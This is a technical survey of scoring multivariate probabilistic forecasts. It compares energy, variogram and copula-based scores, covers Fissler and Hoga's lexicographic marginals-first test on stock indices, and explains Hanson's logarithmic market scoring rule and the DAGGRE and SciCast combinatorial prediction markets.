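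Their third simulation is closer to a set of linked questions. A person showers every morning at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, causing a peak in electricity use in exactly one of the three hours. One wrong forecast has the right marginal for every hour but treats the hours as independent, so it gives a probability of about 30% to no peak and about 4% to three peaks. The energy score identified all seven wrong forecasts, including this one, from 32 mornings of data, while the variogram score failed on some of them.

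These results depend on large samples from the forecast. In the shower example, the energy score needed about 1,000 draws to reach its full power against some of the wrong forecasts, and even 16,384 may have been too few for the subtlest ones. Ziel and Berk note that published weather studies had used ensembles of 8, 19 or 51 members.

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, reached a different conclusion using more realistic forecasts. They fitted eight statistical models to daily data on eight exchange rates, eight interest rates and eight commodity indices. They treated each model in turn as the truth, used it to generate 5,000 outcomes for each of 198 dates, and tested how well the scores distinguished it from the other seven. When the true model had changing volatility and correlations, a wrong model scored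 better on a single outcome 31–32% of the time under the variogram score with p = 0.5. This rose to 39–42% under the energy score and the variogram score with p = 1, and to 50–54% under the variogram score with p = 2.

They therefore preferred the variogram score with p = 0.5. But their results support Ziel and Berk's objection to percentages. The variogram score with p = 2 made the most mistakes, even though it had by far the largest average ratio of the models' scores to the true model's, 78 compared with 1.2 for the energy score. A few enormous scores had inflated the ratio.

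Much of the disagreement about which score is better probably comes from which errors each study tested. Average daily returns are close to zero in all eight models, so the models differ mainly in spread, shape and correlation. Comparing them leaves almost untested the variogram score's main weakness, which is that it can't detect a bias shared by all the variables. Ziel and Berk's test of a shared bias is more relevant for an organiser who cares about marginals, and for that purpose the energy score's weak response to dependence is the less serious fault.

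### How many observations it takes

Propriety concerns a score's average, and a real evaluation may have too few observations to reveal that average. Marcotte and colleagues tested how often the common scores detect an error in practice. They constructed 19 types of error and sized each so that the log score, applied to 30 observed outcomes, would detect it 80% of the time (a statistical power of 0.8). They allowed false alarms 5% of the time, so a score with a power of 0.05 is useless for detecting that error.

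When the forecast had the wrong mean for every variable, the average CRPS and the energy score had a power of about 0.8, but the variogram score had a power of 0.10. When the forecast left out correlations between all the variables, the average CRPS had a power of about 0.08, and the energy and variogram scores had a power of about 0.25. To match the log score on missing correlations, the energy and variogram scores would need hundreds or thousands of observed outcomes instead of 30.

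They then turned to solar power, with 9,864 linked values per forecast, 30 observed outcomes and 100 draws from each forecast. Because nobody knows the true distribution of solar output, they fitted a model to real data and treated it as the truth. They introduced three errors and calculated how much each would cost the manager of the solar plants:

| Error in the forecast | Lost profit | Power of CRPS | Power of energy score | Power of variogram score |
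|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every value multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to every value | 5.1% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The most damaging error was entirely in the marginals, and both joint scores mostly failed to detect it. The variogram score can't detect it however much data there is. The energy score is strictly proper and would detect it with enough outcomes, but 30 were too few for forecasts with nearly 10,000 values each. Strict propriety gives limited protection against false marginals when the set is large and the outcomes are few. The log score detected all three errors every time.

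Many published comparisons use even less data. Marcotte and colleagues list six popular data sets for comparing forecasting models. Each forecast covers between 240 and 60,000 values, but five of the data sets have only five or seven evaluation periods. If an AI forecaster answered several hundred linked questions that each resolve once, the outcomes would provide just one observation of the whole set.

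### Reporting the marginals separately

The usual remedy is to publish a score for each quantity alongside the joint score. Ziel and Berk recommend this even though they defend the energy score, because the separate scores also show which quantities a model gets wrong. Marcotte and colleagues found that the CRPS and the variogram score complement each other, since one generally had high power where the other had little. Pic and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper, recommend comparing forecasts with several scores because a proper score is not necessarily informative.

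Software doesn't always encourage scoring the marginals. *Scoring multivariate forecasts*, the guide to the forecast evaluation package scoringutils, explains that the package calculates the energy and variogram scores by default for joint forecasts given as samples. Users have to request the marginal scores separately.

Forecasters can also use diagrams such as the rank histogram, which counts how often the observed value ranked lowest, second lowest, and so on among the ensemble's forecasts. The histogram should be roughly flat if the forecasts are reliable. *Casting Light on Dependency Structures in Ensemble Forecasts with the 2-D Rank* (2025) extends the method to two quantities at a time. These diagrams help people find errors, but they don't provide a score to optimise.

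An organiser who needs a single number could add the scores together. For two yes/no questions, the sum of the two Brier scores and the variogram score is strictly proper for the joint forecast, because the marginals and the probability that the answers differ determine the whole joint distribution. In the example, the probability that both answers are yes must be (0.90 + 0.80 − 0.20)/2 = 0.75.

A forecaster who states false marginals can still get a better total than one who states them correctly, if the second makes a different mistake. Suppose one forecaster states marginals of 0.86 and 0.76 instead of 0.90 and 0.80, but gives the correct probability of 0.20 that the answers will differ. The false marginals add 0.0032 to the expected total. A second forecaster states both marginals correctly but assumes the answers are independent, which adds 0.0036. The first forecaster has the lower,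 and therefore better, expected total, and only the separate Brier scores show which forecaster's marginals were correct.

### Scoring one answer given another

In *Scoring rule nets*, Roordink and Hess (2024) build the marginals into the joint score. Their Conditional CRPS is a sum of ordinary CRPS terms, each of which scores the forecast for one quantity, either by itself or given the observed values of some of the others. This makes it a composite score, which is proper whichever terms it includes. They prove that, for distributions that are discrete or have a density, it is strictly proper if it includes a complete chain of terms that scores each quantity given all the earlier ones.

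For yes/no questions, each term is a Brier score. In the two-question example, the organiser scores the first answer against 0.90, then scores the second against 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 if the first answer was yes, or 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 if it was no. The expected loss is 0.24 for the honest forecast, 0.25 for the forecast that assumes independence, and 0.99 for the mirror image.

A joint score can barely penalize wrong marginals if it includes only conditional terms. To show that their score responds to wrong correlations, Roordink and Hess used a version that scores each of two quantities given the other and neither by itself. This worked for their normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.4. But suppose two yes/no questions are near-duplicates: both answers are yes with probability 0.89, both are no with probability 0.09, and the two mixed results have probability 0.01 each. Each marginal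 is 0.90. A forecaster who swaps the 0.89 and the 0.09 reports marginals of 0.10, which adds 1.28 to the summed Brier score but only 0.016 to a score made up of the two conditional terms. If the answers are certain to match, the conditional score adds no penalty, because once one answer is known, every forecaster predicts the other perfectly.

Roordink and Hess avoided this problem when they trained neural networks with their score, Conditional CRPS, by scoring every quantity both by itself and given each of the others in turn. They compared these networks with similar ones trained on a version of the log score, using data about births, air pollution and solar radiation. They tested the forecasts with the energy score and three variogram scores. The simpler networks trained on Conditional CRPS did better in 23 of 28 comparisons, and the more flexible ones in 18 of 28, but no method was consistently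 the best. The tests also don't show directly whether the training improved the marginals, because all of the test scores were joint scores.

Conditional scores are harder to apply to weather ensembles. If the observed wind at the first site is 7.3 metres per second, a 50-member ensemble may contain no run with exactly that value, so the forecaster needs a fitted model to forecast the second site given that observation. Yes/no questions avoid this problem, but a complete chain requires a full joint forecast, which takes 1,023 numbers for ten questions and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Using only single questions and pairs takes 55 numbers for ten questions and 5,050 for a hundred, but leaves out any dependence that appears only among three or more answers.

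## Stock indices: scoring marginals first and dependence second

An investor who holds shares in several countries needs to know how likely each market is to fall and how likely the markets are to fall together. A single score for both can hide false marginals, as with the joint scores for weather. In *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?*, Fissler and Hoga (2024) propose ranking forecasters by their marginals first and comparing dependence only between forecasters whose marginals are equally good.

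They describe dependence with a copula. To construct one, replace each day's return on a stock index with its rank in the forecast, meaning the probability the forecast gave to a return that low or lower. If the forecast gave a probability of 0.3 to a loss of 0.5% or worse, a loss of exactly 0.5% has rank 0.3. When the marginal forecast for an index is correct, its ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days, whichever index it is. The copula is the joint distribution of the ranks, so it contains the dependence and nothing about the marginals. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution combines a set of marginals with a copula:

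F(y₁, …, y_d) = C(F₁(y₁), …, F_d(y_d)).

Here Fᵢ gives the probability that quantity i is at most yᵢ, F gives the probability that this holds for all the quantities at once, and C is the copula. If the quantities are continuous, C is unique.

Copulas have a bad reputation outside statistics because of the 2008 financial crisis. According to *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (Huk, Wang and Bresar, 2026), the financial industry had relied on copulas of a fixed shape that treated the most extreme losses on different assets as unrelated, although most assets fall together in a crash.

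### Splitting the log score

The log score of a joint forecast splits exactly into marginals and dependence. A joint density is the product of the marginal densities f₁, …, f_d and the copula's density c, so

joint log loss = −ln f₁(y₁) − … − ln f_d(y_d) − ln c(u₁, …, u_d),

where u₁, …, u_d are the ranks of the outcomes. For yes/no questions, the last term is minus the logarithm of a ratio: the joint probability of the answers that came true, divided by the product of their marginal probabilities. This dependence term is zero for a forecaster who treats the questions as independent. It is negative, and so lowers the loss, if the forecast gave the actual combination of answers more probability than independence would have.

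Return to the election with ten policies, where all eleven true marginals are 0.5. One forecaster gives A a probability of 0.8 but states the correct probability of each policy under each winner. Its marginal for every policy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so it is wrong on all eleven questions. Another forecaster states 0.5 for everything and treats the questions as independent. Their expected losses in nats, alongside those of a forecaster who reports the full truth, are:

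| Forecast | Marginal terms | Dependence term | Joint log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full truth | 7.62 | −3.68 | 3.94 |
| A at 0.8, policies at 0.74 | 9.16 | −4.99 | 4.17 |
| True marginals, independent | 7.62 | 0 | 7.62 |

The forecaster with eleven false marginals easily beats the one with eleven true marginals. It would still have the lower expected loss even if it gave A a probability of 0.9998, which would raise its policy marginals to 0.90.

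This doesn't contradict the log score's strict propriety, which guarantees only that the exact truth has the best expected score. Fissler and Hoga stress that strict propriety, which they regard as a minimum requirement, doesn't determine how a score ranks two wrong forecasts. There are a few exceptions. For example, a forecaster who correctly uses more information can expect to do at least as well as one who correctly uses less. But no forecaster is likely to get all 2,048 probabilities in the election example right, so an organiser will nearly always be ranking imperfect forecasts.

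The ranking by joint log loss is reasonable for some purposes. The forecaster with false marginals gives a probability of 0.28 that all ten policies become law, which is much closer to the true 0.17 than the 0.001 from the forecaster who assumes independence. But the forecaster who assumes independence would be more useful to a reader who looks up the probability of a single policy.

### The dependence term by itself

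In the table, the false forecaster has a better dependence term than the honest one, −4.99 against −3.68, so publishing that term separately would not solve the problem.

A smaller example shows why. Two events always agree, so either both happen or neither does, and each has a probability of 0.5. A forecaster who knows that they agree reports a probability of q that both happen and 1 − q that neither does. If both happen, the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the marginals is q/q², or 1/q. If neither happens, it is 1/(1 − q). The expected logarithm of the ratio is therefore −½ ln(q(1 − q)):

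| Reported marginal q | Expected log ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 2.31 |
| 0.999 | 3.45 |

A higher ratio means a lower loss, so the honest report is the worst one possible, and the gain from exaggerating has no limit. When the forecaster gives each event a probability of 0.99 and neither happens, the forecaster's joint probability for that outcome is 0.01. This is 100 times the 0.0001 that the same marginals would imply if the events were independent. The false marginals therefore earn the forecaster extra credit for predicting an agreement that was certain anyway.

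The marginal terms in the full log score prevent this by penalising the false q twice, once for each event, while the dependence term cancels only one of the penalties. If an organiser averages the two marginal losses instead of adding them, the total with the dependence term is zero whatever the forecaster reports and whatever happens. With three or more events that always agree, averaging makes the honest report the worst one.

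### Why dependence has no proper score of its own

A different scoring formula would not help, because Fissler and Hoga prove that copulas are not elicitable. This means that no score computed only from the reported copula and the outcomes makes the true copula the single best report.

The election example illustrates the argument. Suppose some score elicited the dependence between policies. Once either A or B has won, the policies are independent, so "independent" must be the report with the lowest expected loss. Before the election, the expected loss of any report is the average of its expected losses in these two cases, so "independent" must be the best report then too. But the policies are strongly dependent before the election, so the score would reward a false answer.

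If an elicitable quantity has the same value under two distributions, it must keep that value under any mixture of them. Statisticians call this property convex level sets. Fissler and Hoga show that copulas lack it. They take a joint distribution with a limited range and shift a copy of it upwards until the two no longer overlap. The shift does not affect the ranks, so both have the same copula. In a mixture of the two, however, the variables are either all low or all high, which adds dependence. Only perfect positive dependence can survive this mixing, so for that case they shift one variable up and the other down.

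### Marginals first

The obstacle disappears if the marginals are given. Two joint forecasts with the same marginals and the same copula are identical, so any strictly proper joint score elicits the copula. Econometricians already compared copulas this way with the log score, and the result shows that they could also use other scores, such as those based on the CRPS. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) applies a related idea to weather by shuffling the ensemble's values separately at each station. This destroys the correlations between stations but keeps every marginal the same, so any change in the score must come from the dependence.

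The given marginals must also be correct. Suppose two independent events each have a probability of 0.8, but the organiser has fixed both marginals at 0.5. The answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a forecaster who has to use the organiser's marginals gets the best expected log loss by stating this probability of a match. Independent events with marginals of 0.5 would match only half the time, so the forecaster's best answer describes two unrelated events as linked.

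When forecasters supply their own marginals, Fissler and Hoga give each forecaster two losses. The marginal loss is a sum of strictly proper scores, one per quantity. The copula loss is a strictly proper score for the reported copula, applied to the ranks of the outcomes. They compare forecasters lexicographically, by marginal loss first and by copula loss only if the marginal losses are equal. A forecaster with a marginal loss of 3 and a copula loss of 5 therefore ranks above one with a marginal loss of 5 and a copula loss of 3.

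Only the full truth is optimal in this order. Any false marginal raises the expected marginal loss, and a lower copula loss cannot make up for it. If all the marginals are true, the ranks follow the true copula, so the copula loss is lowest for the forecaster who reports that copula. If the marginals are wrong, this guarantee no longer holds, and a forecaster with the true copula may lose to one with a false copula.

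### The two-step test

*Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (Fissler and Hoga, 2021) introduced this kind of ordering for a different problem, in which regulators want to know how large a bank's losses could become if the market is in distress. No single score elicits that quantity, even together with the threshold that defines distress, but two scores compared in strict order elicit both.

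They found that a strict lexicographic order causes trouble with real data. Two forecasters' average losses are almost never exactly equal, so a one-sided test of whether one forecaster is better would depend entirely on the first loss. The forecasts that regulators cared about, which were scored second, would never count.

Fissler and Hoga treat forecasters as tied if the data show no significant difference between them. For copulas, they first compare two forecasters' average marginal losses, using a version of the Diebold–Mariano test. If the difference is significant, they stop and attribute the result to the marginals. Otherwise they compare the copula losses. They set the thresholds so that each step has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, or 5% in total. The second step can be two-sided, to test whether the forecasters differ, or one-sided, to test whether one is better. They call the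 version with a one-sided second step "one and a half-sided".

They checked the method on simulated returns for five assets. Each forecaster knew the true model, but random errors of up to 10% or up to 50% distorted its parameters every day. The table shows how often the two-sided version found a difference at each step, in percent of 10,000 simulations:

| What differs between the forecasters | Marginal step, 150 days | Copula step, 150 days | Marginal step, 300 days | Copula step, 300 days |
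|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Copula only, small marginal errors | 2.2 | 58.8 | 2.3 | 88.6 |
| Copula only, large marginal errors | 2.3 | 24.4 | 2.4 | 49.5 |
| Marginals only | 35.1 | 2.4 | 70.0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 34.8 | 27.6 | 70.7 | 24.0 |

The test nearly always attributed a difference to the right source. But when both forecasters had large marginal errors, it was about half as likely to detect that one had a better copula. The errors in these simulations were random and centred on the truth, so the results are weak evidence about forecasters who deliberately shade every marginal in the same direction.

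### Five stock indices

Fissler and Hoga then compared seven models of daily returns on the main stock indices of the United States, Germany, France, Hong Kong and Japan. They fitted the models to six years of data and tested them on 223 days in 2022. Five are GARCH models, in which large price moves tend to follow other large moves. Of these, the CCC models keep correlations constant, the DCC models let them change, and GO-GARCH builds the returns from hidden factors. The two GAS models adjust their parameters each day according to how well they predicted the latest returns. A "t" marks models that allow for more extreme returns than a normal distribution does.

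With log scores, the marginal and copula losses add up to the joint log loss. The losses are negative because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

| Model | Marginal loss | Copula loss | Joint log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCC, normal | −13.76 | −1.30 | −15.06 |
| DCC, t | −13.80 | −1.33 | −15.13 |
| CCC, normal | −13.76 | −1.26 | −15.02 |
| CCC, t | −13.86 | −1.29 | −15.15 |
| GO-GARCH | −13.81 | −1.27 | −15.08 |
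| GAS, normal | −6.12 | −1.10 | −7.22 |
| GAS, t | −13.85 | −1.11 | −14.96 |

The two-sided test found a difference in the marginals for nine of the 21 pairs of models and a difference in the copula for four. It could not distinguish between the models in the other eight pairs. The normal GAS model had significantly worse marginals than every other model. The t version of CCC had significantly better marginals than the other CCC model and both DCC models.

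The comparison between the t versions of DCC and GAS shows why it is useful to allow for ties. If the losses are compared in strict order, GAS wins because its marginal loss is 0.05 lower, even though its copula is much worse. The test found no significant difference between their marginals, so the copulas decided the result in favor of DCC. A test of the joint log loss also found a significant difference between the two models, but it could not show that the copula was responsible.

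The application covers a single year. Even if all seven models were equally good, a test at the 5% level would find a difference in about one of the 21 pairs on average. Conditional forecasts need even more data. In 2021, Fissler and Hoga considered the one-year evaluation period in international banking rules too short for forecasts of losses in a distressed market. If distress means the worst 5% of days, a year contains only about a dozen such days.

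### What strict priority costs

Under strict priority, even a small loss on the marginals outweighs any gain on dependence. Suppose a forecaster in the election example understands the dependence perfectly but gives A a probability of 0.51, so that its policy marginals are 0.508. This raises its expected marginal log loss by 0.0015 nats. It therefore ranks below the forecaster who states 0.5 everywhere and assumes independence, even though its probability of 0.18 for all ten policies becoming law is almost exactly right.

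The two-step test would avoid this result, because an organiser would need about 100,000 independent elections of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small marginal error. But when data are scarce, the test would also tolerate serious errors. Detecting the forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.8 would take about 100 elections. An organiser with only one election could not tell that forecaster's marginals from the true ones.

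The lexicographic order also can't be expressed as a single number, as Fissler and Hoga point out, so an organiser can't use it directly as a prize formula or a training objective. The closest substitute is to give the marginals extra weight by adding a multiple of their summed log losses to the joint log loss. Any positive multiple produces another strictly proper score. With a multiple of three, the forecaster who states 0.8 for A ranks below the one who assumes independence. For a forecaster who states 0.6, the multiple would have to be 25. No fixed multiple works for every false report, though a large one penalises all but the smallest distortions heavily.

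### Multiplying the two scores

Ziel and Berk's earlier marginal-copula score combines the same two components into one number by multiplying a marginal score, such as the summed CRPS, by a copula score, such as the energy score of the ranks. They multiply because the CRPS has units and the copula score does not. If they added the two scores, switching from kilowatt-hours to megawatt-hours would change how much the marginals counted.

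A product allows the trade-off that strict order forbids. Their forecasts of monthly airline passenger numbers provide an example. One model predicts each month from the previous 12 and another from the previous 13. They also tested versions with practically the same marginals but an artificial dependence, in which the random errors of neighbouring months always move together:

| Model | CRPS | Copula energy score | Marginal-copula score |
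|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, artificial dependence | 28.3 | 0.304 | 8.6 |
| 13 months, ordinary | 33.9 | 0.114 | 3.9 |

Strict priority would favour the 12-month model for its better marginals. The marginal-copula score strongly favours the other, as does the ordinary energy score.

Ziel and Berk prove that their score is strictly proper for continuous quantities, but their theorem assumes that the organiser calculates the outcomes' ranks from the true marginals, which nobody knows. They warn that if the organiser uses the forecaster's own marginals instead, a forecast with false marginals can get a better copula score than the truth. For instance, if a forecaster overstates the variance of every quantity, most outcomes will have ranks near 0.5. Middle ranks are on average closer to the forecast's scenarios, which lowers the energy score.

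They fix this by sorting each quantity's ranks from all N forecast periods and replacing them with evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, so the marginals look correct whatever the forecaster said. This works for a long series of similar forecasts, but not for a question that resolves only once.

The marginal-copula score was also less powerful than the energy score it was meant to improve on. In the simulation with six equally serious errors, its average test statistics were between about 2 and 5, compared with 3 to 8 for the energy score. In a version of the shower example with nine possible hours instead of three, the marginal-copula score could no longer distinguish the truth from the forecast that treats the hours as independent, but the energy score still could.

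### Training a forecaster in two steps

The same ordering can guide how developers build a forecaster. Fissler and Hoga argue that, because copulas are not elicitable, one must generally estimate the marginals first and then fit the copula to the resulting ranks. Huk and colleagues tried this with neural networks on the prices of nine cryptocurrencies in 2022. They first trained a separate model of each currency's next ten-minute return. Another network then learned the dependence by distinguishing real combinations of ranks from combinations with the dependence removed. They compared the result with two diffusion models, CSDI and TMDM, that learn all nine currencies together. They believe training on one joint objective often harms the marginals.

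Their evidence is mixed. The two-step model's marginals were better calibrated, especially for extreme returns, which the joint models produced too rarely. But its average CRPS was 0.00176, worse than TMDM's 0.00166 and CSDI's 0.00164. The two-step model had the best CRPS when more than two currencies made extreme moves, 0.0032 compared with 0.0036 and 0.0037. However, selecting periods by their outcomes favours forecasts that exaggerate the chance of extremes, for the same reason that outcome-dependent weights distort reports. The models also differed in design and in the information they received, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training the marginals first. Huk and colleagues acknowledge that errors in their method's marginals carry over into the dependence.

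### Yes/no questions

Most of these theorems assume continuous quantities, but an AI forecaster's questions often have only two answers. The rank of a yes/no answer takes only two values, so ranks can't spread evenly between 0 and 1 even when the marginal is correct. Many copulas also fit the same joint forecast, because for two questions with given marginals, the probability of two yes answers determines the joint forecast but fixes the copula at only one point. Ziel and Berk can guarantee only that their score is proper in such cases, so a false forecast may score as well as the true one.

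The log ratio is the obvious replacement for the copula loss, but it is risky in a two-step test. If there were too few elections to detect false marginals, the test would go on to compare dependence terms, where the forecaster who gives A a probability of 0.8 beats the honest one by 1.31 nats on average.

It is safer to compare the summed marginal scores first and a strictly proper joint score second, which requires no ranks or copula. False marginals still lose at the first step, and among forecasts with true marginals, only the true joint forecast minimises the joint score. If the first step fails to separate the false forecaster from the honest one, the honest one still has the lower joint log loss, 3.94 against 4.17. But a forecaster who states every marginal correctly and assumes independence can lose to the false one. With only a few elections, the two would probably tie on the marginals,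 and the false forecaster would then win on joint log loss, 4.17 against 7.62.

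## Combinatorial prediction markets: betting on one event given another

A prediction market sells contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract paying $1 when candidate A wins trades at 70 cents, observers read the price as a 0.7 probability that A wins. A combinatorial prediction market also takes bets on combinations of events and on one event given another, such as a policy becoming law if A wins. The economist Robin Hanson worked out how to run such a market with a scoring rule, and proved that only the log score lets a trader correct a conditional probability without changing the marginal probability of the condition.

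### Paying for improvements

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) argues that scoring rules and ordinary betting markets fail in opposite situations. A betting market needs at least two people who want to bet on the same event, so it yields no information when only one person knows about that event. A scoring rule works with one person, but if ten people report ten different probabilities, the organiser still has to combine them.

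Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule. The market always displays a current forecast, which anyone may change. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives

payment = S(old forecast, outcome) − S(new forecast, outcome),

where S is a proper score, stated as a loss. A trader who improved the forecast makes money and one who made it worse has to pay. No trader can change the old forecast, so each maximises its expected payment by minimising the expected loss of the new one, which it does by stating what it believes.

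Suppose the market uses the log score and starts at 0.5. One trader moves the forecast to 0.8, and a second moves it down to 0.7. If the event happens, the first gains 0.47 and the second loses 0.13. If it doesn't, the first loses 0.92 and the second gains 0.41. In total, the sponsor pays 0.34 if the event happens and receives 0.51 if it doesn't, the same as for a single move from 0.5 to 0.7, because the terms for the 0.8 forecast cancel. In practice the sponsor multiplies all payments by a constant b, which sets how much money is at stake.

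The argument for honesty covers one trade at a time, but a trader who expects to trade again may gain by misleading others first and correcting the forecast later. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) accepts that people may be tempted to lie along the way, but argues that in theory repeated payments should still lead them to a common estimate.

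Traders can also be programs. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun et al., 2012) cites earlier work in which markets with machine learning models as traders often beat leading methods of combining such models, partly because each model could limit its bets to the cases it handled well. If an AI forecaster is the only trader, the market pays it for improving on the starting forecast.

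### One market for every combination

In a combinatorial prediction market, the current forecast is a joint distribution. A trader may edit any part of it, and the market then recalculates the rest. For example, George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) describes a market in which forecasters have linked cherry production to honeybee numbers. If they raise the estimated share of bee colonies lost over the winter, the market lowers its estimate of the cherry harvest.

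With the log score, covering all the combinations costs the sponsor nothing extra. In the election with ten policies, eleven separate markets that start at 0.5 can cost at most 11 × b ln 2 = 7.62b. A joint market that starts with all 2,048 combinations equally likely can cost at most b ln 2,048, which is also 7.62b. A sponsor who knows how the policies depend on the winner can start the joint market at probabilities that reflect this, and expects to pay at most 3.94b.

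### Hanson's theorem

Suppose the market gives A a 0.5 chance of winning, and gives one policy a 0.5 chance of becoming law if A wins and 0.1 if B wins. A trader knows that the policy's chance if A wins should be 0.9, but has no opinion about the election. It therefore wants a bet that pays nothing and costs nothing if B wins. The table shows the market after such a bet under the log score and under the four-outcome Brier score, which Hanson calls the quadratic rule.

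| Outcome | Before | After, log | After, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins, policy passes | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.392 |
| A wins, policy fails | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.044 |
| B wins, policy passes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.082 |
| B wins, policy fails | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.482 |
| Probability that A wins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.435 |

Both bets raise the policy's probability given a win for A to 0.9. But under the quadratic rule, A's chance of winning falls to 0.435, although the trader has staked nothing on the election. The Brier loss in any outcome includes the squares of all four probabilities. Concentrating A's probability in one of the two outcomes where A wins increases the sum of those squares, which raises the loss if B wins. To keep the trader's payment at zero if B wins, the market has to raise the probabilities of both outcomes where B wins, which lowers A's chance. The trader could keep A at 0.50 only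 by agreeing to lose 0.08 if B wins, which would be a bet on the election.

The log score prevents a bet that counts only if A wins from changing the probability that A wins. When an outcome happens, the trader receives the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The bet must pay zero in every outcome in which B wins, and the logarithm of a ratio is zero only if the ratio is 1, so the probabilities of those outcomes don't change. They add up to the probability that B wins, so that stays the same, and so does the probability that A wins.

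The bet also preserves the other nine policies' relationships. The trader's payment is the same in every outcome where A wins and the first policy passes, so the market multiplies the probabilities of those outcomes by the same factor. If the policies were independent given the winner before the bet, they still are afterwards.

Hanson also proved the converse, that with three or more outcomes only the log score has this property. His proof uses differential equations, but there is a shorter argument for smooth scores. If a bet between two outcomes never moves the probability of a third, then shifting probability between those two can't affect the score when the third happens. Since this holds for every pair, the loss when an outcome happens can depend only on that outcome's stated probability p, and can be written s(p). For honesty to be optimal, p × s′(p) must be equal for all the outcomes,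 because otherwise the forecaster would gain by moving a little probability from one to another. With three outcomes, two of the probabilities can vary independently while the third adjusts to keep the total at 1, so p × s′(p) must be a constant. The only losses with that property are multiples of −ln p, plus a constant. With two outcomes, one probability fixes the other and the argument fails, which is why the Brier score causes no trouble on a single yes/no question.

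### Scoring one conditional question at a time

The log score has a related advantage for a single forecaster. The probability of two answers together is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−ln P(winner and policy) = −ln P(winner) − ln P(policy given winner).

The joint log loss is therefore the loss on the election plus the loss on the policy, given who won. In the election example, the honest forecaster expects to lose 0.69 on the winner and 0.33 on each policy once the winner is known. The total for the election and all ten policies is 3.94, the joint log loss calculated in the previous section.

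An organiser can use this to score a joint forecast without asking for 2,048 probabilities. It asks about the election, announces the winner, asks about the first policy, announces that result, and so on. The order of the questions does not affect the total log loss, but it can affect the total Brier loss. Take the forecaster from the weather section who gives probabilities of 0.75 to two yes answers, 0.15 to a yes on the first question only and 0.05 to a yes on the second only. If both answers are yes, its log loss is 0.29 in either order. Its total Brier loss is 0.038 if the organiser starts with the first question and 0.044 if it starts with the second.

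Asking the questions in sequence has a drawback for anyone who wants marginals. The forecaster never has to say, before the election, that a policy has a 0.5 chance of becoming law. It gives 0.9 or 0.1 afterwards, and nobody checks what it would have said if the other candidate had won. Because the total score is the joint log score, good conditional answers can still make up for a false probability on the election.

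### When the condition fails

The organiser can instead ask all the conditional questions before the election and cancel those whose condition fails. If q is the reported probability of a policy given that A wins, the expected loss is

P(A wins) × E[S(q, Y) given that A wins].

The probability that A wins acts as a fixed weight on the expected score, set in advance, so the scoring stays proper but gives little incentive when A is unlikely to win. The table shows the expected Brier penalty for stating 0.7 when the true conditional probability is 0.9. It also shows the expected profit from correcting a conditional price from 0.5 to 0.9 in a log market, before multiplying by b.

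| Probability of the condition | Penalty for stating 0.7 | Profit from correcting the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |

If a condition has a 1% chance of occurring, a forecaster has almost no reason to think carefully about its answer. The organiser could multiply the score by 100, but would then have to make or collect very large payments whenever the condition occurred. It would also have to fix the multiplier in advance, because if it divided the Brier loss by the forecaster's own probability for the condition, the forecaster could reduce its expected loss by overstating that probability.

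The formula also assumes that the report does not affect whether the condition occurs. This assumption can fail when conditional estimates guide decisions, such as whether a company should dismiss its chief executive, a use that Hanson's 2003 paper suggests. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two projects has the higher market probability of success, and will cancel all bets on the other. The market correctly gives the first project 0.6. It gives the second 0.3, but a trader knows that the right figure is 0.5. Correcting the price to 0.5 earns the trader nothing, because the company still chooses the first project and cancels the bet. If the trader falsely raises the price to 0.61, the company chooses the second project, which is worse, and the trader expects to gain 0.06.

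### DAGGRE and SciCast

Hanson and colleagues at George Mason University ran two public markets on these principles, with funding from the US intelligence services' research agency. *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes both. DAGGRE covered world events and ran from October 2011 to May 2013, adding conditional bets in October 2012. It had about 100 open questions at a time. More than 3,000 people made at least one forecast, but on an average day about 20 people made a total of 80 forecasts. SciCast covered science and technology and ran from November 2013 to 2015. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that it had over 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day.

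The main technical problem was the number of combinations. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock and Xia, 2012) gives the example of a 64-team basketball tournament, whose 63 games have about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of results. Computing exact log-score prices for such markets is #P-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the number of events grows.

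Both markets therefore stored the joint distribution as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each question to the few others it directly depends on. For example, SciCast linked the volume of Arctic sea ice to its thickness and extent. Listing the full joint distribution for one group of 18 linked SciCast questions would have taken more than 200 billion probabilities, but the network needed about 1,500. The software sorts the questions into overlapping clusters and passes each change from cluster to cluster. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, so the method works only if most questions have few direct links.

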